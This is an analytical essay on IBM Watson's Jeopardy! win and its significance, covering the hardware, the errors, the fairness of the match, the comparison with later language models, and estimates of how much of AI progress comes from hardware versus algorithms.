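Watson ran on 90 of IBM's Power 750 servers, each with 32 cores. Together they had 16 terabytes of memory and could do just over 80 trillion FLOP/s, or about 35 times the theoretical peak of the iPhone 16 Pro's chip. Thousands of businesses used the same model of server, whereas IBM's earlier chess computer, Deep Blue, had 480 chips made specially for chess.

According to IBM's blog post *Watson*, the data that Watson used to find and check answers took up less than 1 terabyte. The machine needed much more memory than that partly because it kept copies of the data on different groups of servers. It loaded everything into memory at the start and didn't read from disks while answering.

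Watson's 80 trillion FLOP/s is useful for comparing hardware, but it's a poor guide to how fast the system worked. Much of Watson's work was searching and parsing text, which doesn't depend mainly on floating-point arithmetic.

The servers filled ten racks, each about the size of a refrigerator, and weighed over 14,000 pounds, according to IBM. That is nearly a quarter of ENIAC's weight. The machine was too big to ship easily to the show's studio in California, so IBM built a *Jeopardy!* set at its research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York.

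### The televised match and the Toronto answer

The match against Jennings and Brad Rutter, another of the show's most successful players, consisted of two games with the scores added together. It finished on January 14, 2011, and aired over three evenings a month later.

Watson couldn't see or hear. It received each clue as a text file just as the clue appeared on the screen. When the buzzers became active, it got an electronic signal and could press its buzzer with a robotic finger, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy*. On the first evening, Watson repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given, because nobody had sent it his response. It did receive the correct answer after each clue, which helped with later clues in the same category.

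After the first evening, Watson and Rutter were tied at $5,000, and Jennings had $2,000. On the second evening, Watson was first to the buzzer 24 times out of 30, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Jeopardy!' challenge, Day 2* (2011). It also found both Daily Doubles, and answered one correctly with only 32% confidence, which would have been too low for it to buzz on an ordinary clue.

The first game ended with a Final Jeopardy clue in the category "U.S. Cities". Contestants had to name the city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second-largest is named after a World War II battle. Jennings and Rutter correctly answered Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway, but Watson answered Toronto.

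Gianchandani (2011) reports in *Watson's Lead Developer* that Watson's estimated chance of being right was 14% for Toronto, 11% for Chicago and 10% for Omaha. On an ordinary clue, Watson would not have buzzed in, but Final Jeopardy required an answer, so it answered Toronto.

According to CIO Insight's *IBM's Watson Wins Jeopardy Match, Despite U.S. Geography Stumble*, Ferrucci explained that Watson ranked a Canadian city first partly because it gave little weight to category names, which "only weakly suggest" the type of answer. Watson would have given more weight to the words "U.S. city" if they had been in the clue itself. He thought the error probably also arose because the United States has several Torontos and the Canadian city's baseball team plays in the American League.

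The developers could have programmed Watson to reject any answer that didn't fit the category, but such rules had worked badly before. Early versions kept failing to name a month in a category about months, so Ferrucci told the team to require one of the usual twelve. Watson then missed a clue about the ninth month of the Muslim calendar, because Ramadan wasn't on the list. Without strict rules, Watson was more flexible, but it could also make mistakes that few people would make.

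Watson had bet only $947 of its $36,681. Players bet before they see the clue, so Watson based its bet on the category and the scores. It was more than $31,000 ahead, and Tesauro and colleagues list US cities among the categories where its confidence tended to be unusually low. Discover's *Jeopardy, Day 2* quotes a report that Watson bet so little because it was unsure of its answer, which can't be right because it hadn't yet seen the clue.

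Watson finished the first game far ahead, with $35,734 to Rutter's $10,400 and Jennings's $4,800. In the second, it again built a lead that nobody could overcome in Final Jeopardy. IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* gives the final totals as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

Two games are a small sample, especially when a few large bets can decide them, so Watson's practice record is better evidence of how well it played. It won 47 of 73 games (64%) against average contestants between October 2009 and March 2010. In the fall of 2010, an improved version won 39 of 55 (71%) against players who had reached at least the semifinals of the show's Tournament of Champions. Tesauro and colleagues estimated from simulations that Watson had about a 71% chance of winning a two-game match against players as good as the show's ten best, so it was the favorite against Jennings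 and Rutter but could easily have lost.

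## What Watson's win did and did not show

People often cite Watson's victory as a sign that cheaper computing brings more capable AI. The win supports this only if hardware deserves much of the credit. Watson had to answer correctly, answer within about three seconds, and buzz and bet sensibly. Hardware mattered a great deal for speed, less directly for accuracy, and hardly at all for strategy.

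### Dividing the credit

Parallel hardware can account for Watson's gain in speed. Dividing the two hours that a clue took on one processor core in 2008 among the final machine's 2,880 cores gives:

7,200 seconds ÷ 2,880 = 2.5 seconds

That is close to the actual average of about three seconds, though partly by coincidence, because the cores and the software had also changed in the meantime.

IBM got this speed by buying more processors rather than waiting for faster ones. A single processor would have needed about 11 doublings to become 2,400 times as fast. Personal computers had been doubling in performance every 1.45 years, so the wait would have been 16 years, and probably much longer because clock speeds had stopped rising in 2007. The processors weren't exotic. *Humans Fight, But Watson's Chips Beat Quiz Champs* (Morgan, 2011) reports that Watson first ran on racks from IBM's Blue Gene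 line of supercomputers, and that IBM switched to midrange servers in 2010 because the broadcast would advertise them.

Accuracy came mainly from better methods. The 2008 version took two hours per clue but already had 70% precision when answering 70% of clues. IBM's older system, PIQUANT, got 13% of clues right, and with 2,880 cores it would have given the same answers sooner. CRN's *IBM's DeepQA Computer Watson Flexes AI Muscle On Jeopardy!* (2011) called Watson "the epitome of throwing hardware at a problem", which fairly describes its speed but not its accuracy. Boris Katz, an MIT researcher who had built an earlier question-answering system, thought IBM had used familiar search techniques but executed them far better than anyone else. In MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011), he singled out Watson's ability to weigh thousands of candidate answers against each other.

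Hardware did help the developers find those methods. They ran 5,500 experiments on IBM's machines in three years, or about five a day. Each experiment took about 2,000 processor-hours, so a single processor could have finished only 13 in that time. The developers could therefore try many more ideas and quickly drop the ones that didn't work.

The day after the final broadcast, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked on his blog whether anyone could have built something like Watson in 2000. At the rate personal computers were improving, a machine of the same size would have been about 120 times slower then. Watson would have needed six minutes per clue, and IBM could have run about 46 experiments in three years instead of 5,500. It would also have had less text to work with, since Wikipedia, which Morgan lists among Watson's sources, only started in 2001. A similar system was therefore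 probably out of reach in 2000, more because its developers would have been slow to learn what worked than because it would have been slow to answer.

Watson's game strategy needed very little hardware. In simulations by Tesauro and colleagues, better strategy raised Watson's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. About 6 of those points came from betting on Daily Doubles, 3 to 9 from the choice of clues, and about 3 from betting in Final Jeopardy. The researchers could test most of these methods on hundreds of thousands of simulated games in a few processor-hours.

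### Was the match fair?

A machine has an advantage on the buzzer. *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (Markoff, 2011) reports that Watson could press it within 10 milliseconds of the signal when its confidence in an answer was high, and that IBM's researchers acknowledged this had helped. People can be that fast only by anticipating the signal, and they risk a lockout if they press too early. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that Watson would buzz in first 80% of the time when two average contestants were also trying, and 73% of the time when the two were among the 100 best players.

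Jennings and Rutter both told reporters that Watson's advantage on the buzzer wasn't necessarily unfair. Rutter said he had beaten Watson to the buzzer a couple of times. In an essay for Slate, Jennings wrote that games between people also depend more often on the fastest thumb than the fastest brain. Speed on the buzzer is part of *Jeopardy!*, so the win was legitimate, but it makes the result a poor measure of how well Watson answered questions.

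Aaronson thought the match would have been much closer without buzzers, and the available figures support this. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (Noever and McKee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which Watson's best answer was right for 75.4% of the clues in the match. Tesauro and colleagues estimate that the ten best human players would have volunteered a right answer to about 78% of clues, and they would have got some more right if forced to guess. Watson was therefore roughly as good as the top players at answering clues, or slightly worse, and it won because it buzzed faster.

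Some viewers suspected that Watson also gained time by receiving the clues as text while the host was still reading them aloud. This objection is weak because Jennings and Rutter could read each clue on a screen during that time. CRN's reviewer rewatched the match looking for such an advantage and found no evidence of it.

The match also left out clues with pictures or sound, and categories the host has to explain. In one such category, "Decode the Postal Codes", contestants had to split the clue "Vain" into the abbreviations for Virginia and Indiana. David Gondek of IBM told Morgan that parsing sentences, finding answers and planning bets were hard enough without adding speech recognition. That is a reasonable limit for a research project, but it means the win was evidence only about written language.

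Two games were also too few to give statistically meaningful results about Watson's ability to answer questions, as Ferrucci and colleagues had written before the match. Morgan reports that Jennings had beaten Watson in a full trial game that January, and the second televised game could have gone differently too. About halfway through the second round of that game, Jennings led $17,000 to $13,873, with one Daily Double left. He had worked out which category it was in and had to choose between two clues. He picked the wrong one, and Watson found the Daily Double on the next turn.

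If Jennings had found it, bet everything and answered correctly, he would have had $38,800 over the two games to Watson's $49,607, with 15 clues and Final Jeopardy still to come. IBM's researchers acknowledged to Markoff that the match might then have been decided by Final Jeopardy.

The practice games are a good reply to the objection about sample size. Watson won 39 of 55 against former champions. If it had been no better than its two opponents, it would have won about 18, and 39 is nearly six standard deviations above that. The games used clues from episodes the show had recorded but not yet broadcast, so Watson couldn't have found them in its text collection. But the games also used real buzzers, so they are better evidence that Watson was strong at *Jeopardy!* than that it knew more than its opponents.

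### Did Watson understand the clues?

The philosopher John Searle objected that Watson understood nothing, however well it played. He made this case in a Wall Street Journal article, which Warthen quotes at length in *Just FYI*. His argument rests on the Chinese room, a thought experiment he published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person inside follows the rules and passes back correct answers without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer does nothing more than this, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

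One reply is that the whole system of person, rulebook and symbols might understand Chinese even if the person, who is only part of it, doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a related thought experiment by the philosopher David Cole. Cole could still understand English even if each of his neurons were conscious and thought only in Chinese, so a system can have an ability that its parts lack.

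The argument from cheaper computers doesn't depend on who is right about this, because premise 3 is about what AI systems can do. Searle disputed the claim that a suitable program really understands language, but not the weaker claim that computers can usefully simulate mental abilities.

A related objection is easier to test. If Watson didn't grasp what clues meant, it should have made mistakes that someone who did would avoid. Its answer of Toronto in the category "U.S. Cities" looks like one. The New Atlantis pointed out that nothing in the clue or the category was strongly associated with Chicago, the correct answer, so a text search had little evidence pointing to it. It added that anyone who knows about Toronto's airports also knows that the city isn't in the United States.

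Gianchandani reports two similar mistakes from Watson's development. One clue was about who, according to Daniel Webster, the government was "made for", "made by" and "answerable to". Watson answered "no one" instead of the people. Another was about something whose end deserved an exclamation point in 1918, and Watson answered "a sentence" instead of World War I.

Katz concluded from such blunders that Watson was not capable of anything like human cognition. A few mistakes aren't enough to show this, since people make silly mistakes too. But Watson's mistakes do suggest that it relied heavily on connections between words in its sources and had little general knowledge to rule out absurd answers.

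### What people made of the win in 2011

Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of AI, told Markoff that nobody would have thought a system like Watson possible 20 years earlier. Ray Kurzweil also wrote glowingly about it. In *Watson: Supercharged Search Engine or Prototype Robot Overlord?*, Ben Goertzel (2011) replied that Watson was much closer to a supercharged search engine. He didn't expect it to start taking over human jobs, but he thought its underlying technologies would probably play a part when human-level AI arrived.

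Jennings was struck by how similar Watson's approach sounded to his own. As he described it, both picked out the key words in a clue, searched their memory for associations, checked the results against the context and buzzed if their confidence was high enough. This is weak evidence that they worked alike, since people have limited insight into how they remember things and nearly any method of answering clues would fit such a broad description.

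Jennings also wrote that he and Rutter were the first knowledge workers to lose their jobs to the new "thinking" machines, and that they wouldn't be the last. But Jeopardy! still uses human contestants, and Jennings now hosts it. A machine that can do a task doesn't necessarily replace the people who do it, especially when the audience wants to watch people.

### Other questions, and medicine

Watson's methods also worked on questions from outside *Jeopardy!*. Otherwise, we could have learned little about AI in general from its win. IBM repeated its test on TREC questions in 2010, and Watson answered 51% of them correctly before any adaptation and 67% afterward, which was nearly as high as its accuracy on new *Jeopardy!* clues.

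The first figure is more informative. In 2008, Watson answered only about 35% of TREC questions without adaptation, so two years of work on *Jeopardy!* added about 16 points on a different test. The methods clearly worked beyond the quiz show. But TREC questions, like *Jeopardy!* clues, were factual and could be answered from a collection of text, and they were more simply worded. Adapting the system also took some work, a few weeks in 2008.

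Medicine was a much harder test than a quiz show. The day after the last broadcast, IBM planned to announce a project with Columbia University and the University of Maryland to build an assistant that could answer doctors' questions. Markoff reported that a version with voice recognition might be available in as little as 18 months.

IBM later sold Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients. Studies presented at a major cancer conference in 2017 were favorable, according to Cancer Health. But that summer, the deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division presented slides that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The medical news site STAT obtained the slides and reported on them a year later, according to Healthcare Dive.

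STAT found no sign that the advice had harmed any patients. According to Fortune (2018), IBM called the report inaccurate and out of date, and said the product now covered 13 cancers.

According to the slides, the problem was how IBM and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center had trained the system. They had used a few hypothetical cases instead of real patient data, and a few specialists' preferences instead of treatment guidelines, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*.

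Watson's developers had thousands of real *Jeopardy!* clues with known answers. Morgan reports that they trained Watson on more than 15,000 of them, and they could test every change to the system on others they had held back. Cancer treatment has no comparable set of known answers, because patients differ, experts disagree, and it can take years to find out whether a treatment worked. A faster computer wouldn't have solved any of these problems.

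The oncology product is only indirect evidence about the system that won the match, because IBM used the Watson name for many products. But it counts against the expectation that success on a quiz show would soon lead to success in medicine.

### From Watson to language models

Later research on question answering mostly moved away from Watson's design. In the mid-2010s, researchers began training neural networks to read a passage and pick out the words that answered a question. A search engine still had to find the passage, but the network did much of what Watson's hand-built scorers had done.

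Language models made the search optional too. A model's parameters store much of what it learned from its training text, so it can often answer a clue by predicting the next words, without a separate program to parse the clue, list the candidates or score the evidence. Deeplearning.ai's newsletter described research suggesting that the best language models could do tasks similar to Watson's "right off the shelf" (*What Language Models Know*).

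Daniel O'Leary's 2023 paper *An analysis of Watson vs. BARD vs. ChatGPT* tested Google's and OpenAI's chatbots on the clues from the 2011 match. The chatbots were about as accurate as Watson on the clues where Watson had been highly confident. However, the clues had been public for 12 years, so the answers may have been in the chatbots' training data.

Noever and McKee's study is much larger. They ran Qwen2.5-14B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba that fits in a 9-gigabyte file, on 529,939 clues from 41 seasons of the show. The model took a median of 0.83 seconds per clue on a single GPU. They also tested a random sample of clues on Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic. The table compares these results with the earlier systems.

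| System | Clues | Right when answering every clue |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT | 500 from the previous 15 years | 13% |
| Watson | The 2011 match | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 529,939 from 1984 to 2025 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8,950 from 2025 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 300 from all seasons | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 300 from 2025 | 95% |

The clues from 2025 were too recent to be in Qwen's training data, and its accuracy on them was only two points lower, so memorized clues can't explain much of its score. The evidence is weaker for Opus, a newer model whose training data may include some of the 2025 clues. Its scores also have a margin of error of about two or three points, because each sample had only 300 clues.

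The comparison with Watson is rough, because the systems answered different clues. It probably understates Qwen's ability, because the scoring software rejected some correct answers for their wording, and the full set of clues presumably includes some that refer to pictures the model couldn't see.

Noever and McKee also write that Watson would have scored zero on clues newer than itself. That is wrong, since Watson won most of its practice games on episodes that hadn't been broadcast yet.

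A clue's difficulty for people, measured by its dollar value, made little difference to Qwen, which got 71% of easy clues right and 64% of hard ones. It did best on science (88%) and places (87%) and worst on wordplay (58%). It got only 48% of Final Jeopardy clues right, but Tesauro and colleagues put average contestants at about 50% and the ten best players at 66%. On Daily Doubles, Qwen got 67% right, compared with 64% for average contestants and 80.5% for the ten best.

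Jennings, who has tried *Jeopardy!* clues on chatbots, told Fox News that they were "very hard to stump" and that language models would "clean Watson's clock". The measurements support him for the strongest models. Opus answered nearly every clue correctly, while Watson reached 94.1% only on the clues it chose to answer.

Watson showed early what computers would be able to do, but later systems succeeded with a different design. Some chatbots search for documents before answering, as Watson did, but Watson wasn't the first system to do that. Goertzel expected Watson's technologies to be part of the path to human-level AI, and that expectation has held up poorly so far.

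IBM's Watson machine had more than enough power to run Qwen in 2011, if somebody had known how to make such a language model. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 14 billion parameters needs about 28 billion FLOP per token, so Watson's 80 trillion FLOP/s would have allowed up to about 2,900 tokens a second. Its 16 terabytes of memory could have held the model's 9-gigabyte file more than a thousand times over.

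Training the model would have been the problem. Qwen2.5-14B learned from 18 trillion tokens, which takes:

6 × 14 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Watson's machine would have needed about 600 years for this, even at its theoretical peak speed. All 5,500 of IBM's experiments together could have used at most about 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth as much. A smaller model would have needed less computing but answered fewer questions correctly. Watson's developers got most of its accuracy from ideas they could test with a few hundred processors, whereas the language models that overtook Watson needed a new method and far more computing than IBM had used.

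## How much of AI's progress comes from hardware

Developers have to put cheaper computing to use before it improves AI, and *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) describes four ways this happens. Faster hardware can improve the results of an existing method, for example by letting a developer train a larger neural network on more data in the same time. It can produce the same results sooner. It can also speed up research by letting researchers run more experiments. Finally, new software can spread a job over many machines, so that a developer with more hardware can use it. One of Brundage's examples is DistBelief, a Google system for training neural networks on large clusters.

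Hardware's effect on research makes its share of AI progress hard to measure. If a laboratory finds a better method after thousands of trial runs, as IBM did with Watson, most studies count the improvement as software progress, even though it might not have found the method on slower machines. Brundage left measuring the four effects to later work.

### Better methods on the same hardware

Researchers can separate software progress from hardware progress by running old and new programs on the same machine. Contests for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems do roughly this, and *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) used them as one source. The other domains were games (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimization problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. Where programs had run on different hardware, Grace tried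 to estimate what faster machines had contributed and credited the rest of the improvement to software.

Grace concluded that gains from better algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which would put hardware's share between a half and two thirds. But the individual results vary a lot. Satisfiability programs improved by 5–15% a year on fixed hardware, while some optimization programs roughly doubled in speed every year. For machine learning, Grace's summary reports shrinking gains in accuracy but does not separate the contributions of hardware and software.

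The sample probably overstates how fast software improves, as Grace warned. People tend to write about algorithms that have improved quickly, and *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, one of the reports Grace mentioned, had a reason to pick impressive examples, as its title shows.

The most dramatic record is for commercial optimization software. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a test of this software on 1,892 problems, all on the same hardware. Its speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of nearly 700,000 times, compared with about 1,500 times from Moore's law over the same period. This record has a similar problem, because the man who designed the benchmark and did the analysis was the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells such software.

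Hernandez and Brown's own measurements are about neural networks. Their yardstick was AlexNet, which set off the boom in neural networks in 2012 with its results on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They retrained AlexNet and a series of later networks, and recorded when each one first matched AlexNet's accuracy. (AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures.) The computing that each network needed was:

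training compute = FLOP per image × images per pass through the data × number of passes

By 2019, a network called EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the data and did half as much arithmetic on each pass. The computing needed had halved about every 16 months over seven years. Moore's law would have given only an 11-fold improvement in that time.

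The factor of 44 depends on when AlexNet's training counts as finished. The network had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have found a factor of 30.

Their method also leaves out ideas that make new capabilities possible. A larger version of DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, could in principle have learned Go. Hernandez and Brown guess that it could easily have needed 1,000 times as much computing as AlphaGo, the program that beat a top professional in 2016. Nobody runs such experiments, so the measurements miss these gains. This is a serious argument for McCarthy's view that AI mostly lacked theory, because no affordable amount of hardware can make up for a bad enough method.

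Measuring progress in dollars instead of operations also captures savings from finding cheaper cloud services and keeping rented chips busy. In a contest to train an image classifier as cheaply as possible, entrants cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60 within about a year. Chip prices can't have changed much in that time, but entrants could save money in both of these ways as well as by improving their methods.

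### What a tenfold increase in computing buys

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of how well systems in five domains performed and how much computing power each used, then fitted a line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

| Domain | Data points | Gain from each tenfold increase in computing | Variation in performance explained |
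|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP's offshore wells) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The last column includes more than hardware's contribution. Computing power and programmers' knowledge both rose fairly steadily for decades, and a regression on computing power alone attributes to it the effects of anything else that improved at the same time. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this when they write that their figure implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use the extra power.

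They defend a causal reading by citing engineers' experiments in these fields. For example, before the US weather agency buys a faster computer, its staff can let the current one work on a forecast for two hours instead of one and see whether the forecast improves. Such tests are good evidence that computing helps, but not that it accounts for 94% of the improvement.

The oil result is the least believable. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that should have raised its drilling success rate by about 230 points, but the rate can't exceed 100%. The regression offsets this gain with a second trend, in which drilling gets harder and the success rate falls by 14 points a year. Because the two large effects nearly cancel, they probably can't be separated with this data. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four oil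 companies, but dropped two for lack of data and a third because its records looked unreliable.

The shares are less convincing than the finding that steady improvement took exponentially more computing in all five domains. The average error of three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. At the growth rate Thompson and colleagues report, the weather agency's computing power rose roughly 100-million-fold over those years. So even where more computing reliably improves results, a thousandfold fall in its price may cut the forecast error by only one degree.

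### Deep Blue and a phone

Chess is a good test of the argument because it has detailed records and a famous victory by brute force. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It could search 200 million positions a second, according to Thompson and colleagues. The hardware makes this figure plausible. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, reported that each chess chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The machine's 480 chips could therefore have searched about a billion a second if all of them had been fully busy, which is very hard to arrange.

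Twelve years later, a program called Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires while running on a phone. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) reports that it won nine games and drew one against a field that included three grandmasters, for a performance rating of 2938. HIARCS, which made the program's chess engine, identifies the phone in *Mercosur Cup 2009* as an HTC Touch HD with a 528 MHz processor.

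Neither company gave a search speed. People usually quote a figure of under 20,000 positions a second, less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. The processor's clock speed limits how high the true figure could be. To match Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, the phone would have had to search each one in fewer than three clock cycles, which is impossible. At 1,000 cycles per position, which is fast for a chess program, it would have searched about 530,000 a second, nearly 400 times fewer than Deep Blue.

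Thompson and colleagues' regression predicts that a program searching 400 times fewer positions would be about 620 rating points weaker, and one searching 10,000 times fewer would be almost 1,000 points weaker. The phone was nowhere near that much weaker than Deep Blue, so better software must have made up most of the difference.

Was it really as strong as Deep Blue? The performance rating of 2938 is higher than any rating Kasparov ever had, but it comes from only ten games against much weaker players. Their average rating was 2427, and the formula is:

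performance rating = average rating of opponents + 400 × log₁₀(score ÷ (1 − score))

With a score of 95%, the second term is 511. If the phone had lost one of the games it won, its score would have been 85% and its performance rating 2728. HIARCS lists the program's rating as 2600 in one place and 2800 in another. The phone was clearly a match for strong grandmasters, but we can't tell from the tournament whether it would have beaten Kasparov.

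Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment which found that a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue did so with far more powerful hardware. Old programs also play much better on modern hardware. Better programs and better hardware can therefore each substitute for a lot of the other. Deep Blue's designers used hardware because they had it and didn't yet have the better programs.

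Hardware's share of the long-run progress in computer chess is uncertain. Programs gained about 38 rating points a year between 1957 and 2019, while the computing power they used grew 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, hardware would account for about 34 of those points, but that figure credits hardware with some gains that came from software. Tests that change only the speed give lower figures. Grace mentions a rule of thumb among chess enthusiasts that each doubling of processor speed adds 60 points, which implies about 28 points a year. When a Swedish rating list switched to faster computers in 2008, the gain from processor speed was at most 30 points per doubling, or 14 points a year. These figures put hardware's share between three quarters and a third or less, and Grace's estimate of about half falls within that range.

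Some of the progress attributed to software also depended on hardware. Robert Houdart, who wrote Houdini, the top-rated chess program in 2013, said in an interview Grace quotes that he took many ideas from open-source programs and that some fans had donated computers for testing.

### Where the growth in training compute comes from

The amount of computing that developers use to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this. Training compute is the amount spent multiplied by the computing each dollar buys, so the two growth factors multiply and their logarithms add. With chip performance per dollar growing by a factor of 1.49 a year and training costs by a factor of 3.5, the shares are:

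cheaper chips: ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5 = 0.40 ÷ 1.61 = 25%

higher spending: ln 3.5 ÷ ln 5 = 1.25 ÷ 1.61 = 78%

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because the three growth rates aren't quite consistent. The rate for chips starts in 2023 and the one for training compute in 2020, while Epoch AI gives no starting date for the growth in costs. If chips improved by 33% a year, as in Epoch AI's older series, their share would be only 18%. Developers have also been training models for longer, which gets more computing out of each chip.

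Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If computing per dollar grew 49% a year, cheaper chips would account for a factor of about 10, leaving a factor of about 1,000 for everything else. A prediction of the size of training runs based only on the price of computing would have been too low by that factor in less than six years.

The chips' share of progress is smaller still when better training methods are counted. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level had been falling by a factor of 2.83 a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in actual computing, that makes about 14-fold annual growth in "effective compute". On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for 15% of that growth, better methods for 39%, and higher spending and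 longer training for the remaining 46%.

The result is similar for the earlier period from 2012 to 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiply the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, for a total of 7.5 million. If hardware improved at the pace of Moore's law, it contributed a factor of 8. On a logarithmic scale, hardware then accounts for 13% of the growth, better methods for 20%, and larger budgets and the ability to use many chips at once for about two thirds. Hernandez and Brown think the 25-fold gain is probably an underestimate, because their method gives no credit for new abilities.

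Cheaper computing matters more than these shares alone would indicate, because they measure growth over a few years and leave out what made the training runs affordable to begin with. Nvidia's chips now offer about 37 times as much performance per dollar as in 2016, so a training run that uses $100 million worth of today's chips would have needed about $3.7 billion worth then, and few companies would have considered it. Falling prices may also be one reason budgets grew, since cheaper computing makes larger experiments worth trying.

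The source of the growth matters a lot for premise 3, though, because chips can keep getting cheaper for as long as engineers find improvements, but no company can raise its spending 3.5-fold every year for long. If spending stayed flat and chips kept improving at 49% a year, training compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every five months.

### The price of a fixed score

People who use AI mostly care about the cost of running a model, not of training it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how quickly that cost falls when the quality of the answers stays the same. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest market price at the time, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It then estimates how the price of a given score changed over time, including only models that offered a better score or a lower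 price than earlier ones.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% range | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after allowing for cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | too few models | too few models |

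The open-weight models help separate technical progress from competition. Anyone can download and run such a model, so the companies that offer it can't charge much more than their costs. If prices fall faster for other models, shrinking profit margins are a likely reason. Gundlach and colleagues then divided the open-weight trend by the improvement in hardware, using a 30% yearly fall in hardware cost. This left a factor of about three a year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include better training data.

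On these figures, cheaper hardware accounts for about 21% of the fall in price on GPQA-Diamond and 15% on AIME. Hardware's share of the growth in effective training compute is similar, although that calculation uses different data.

The factor of three is uncertain. It is what remains after subtracting the estimated effects of hardware and competition, so any error in those estimates changes it. It also depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model on GPQA-Diamond, the price of a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the improvement in hardware alone. They suggest that developers of the other models were aiming for something else, such as speed. The data on software repair are so sparse that the price there may not have fallen at all.

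Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even as prices fall. In an example from the paper, prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, so the best result costs ten times as much as before. Much of the extra computing goes to larger models and to models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

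Some of the recent progress came from spending more on each answer. Among the best-value models, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference for mathematics and software, perhaps because developers improved those skills through extra training, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

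### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for hardware is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it for good results). Sutton argued that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This is satisfying and helps for a while, but then progress stalls, and a more general method that can use much more computing overtakes their programs. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing. He thought the underlying reason for this pattern was the long fall in the price of computing.

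Premise 3, that cheaper computing yields more capable AI, depends on researchers using methods that can make use of it. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, but Go programs began to make good use of extra hardware only after 2006, when programmers adopted a search method that tries out promising moves in many simulated games. That may be part of the reason computing power explains much less of the variation in performance in Go than in chess.

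Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who long taught at MIT, replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had shifted to other parts of the work, such as designing image-recognition networks to identify an object wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks also objected that such networks need far more examples than a child does, and that researchers could no longer count on Moore's law.

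The improvements behind Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain were human inventions, such as shortcuts that carry signals past some of a network's layers. This supports Brooks. But most of these inventions had little to do with photographs in particular and could help with many other tasks, so they aren't the built-in knowledge that Sutton warned against. Brooks and Sutton disagree less about the evidence than about how to describe it, since Sutton never denied that people have to invent the general methods.

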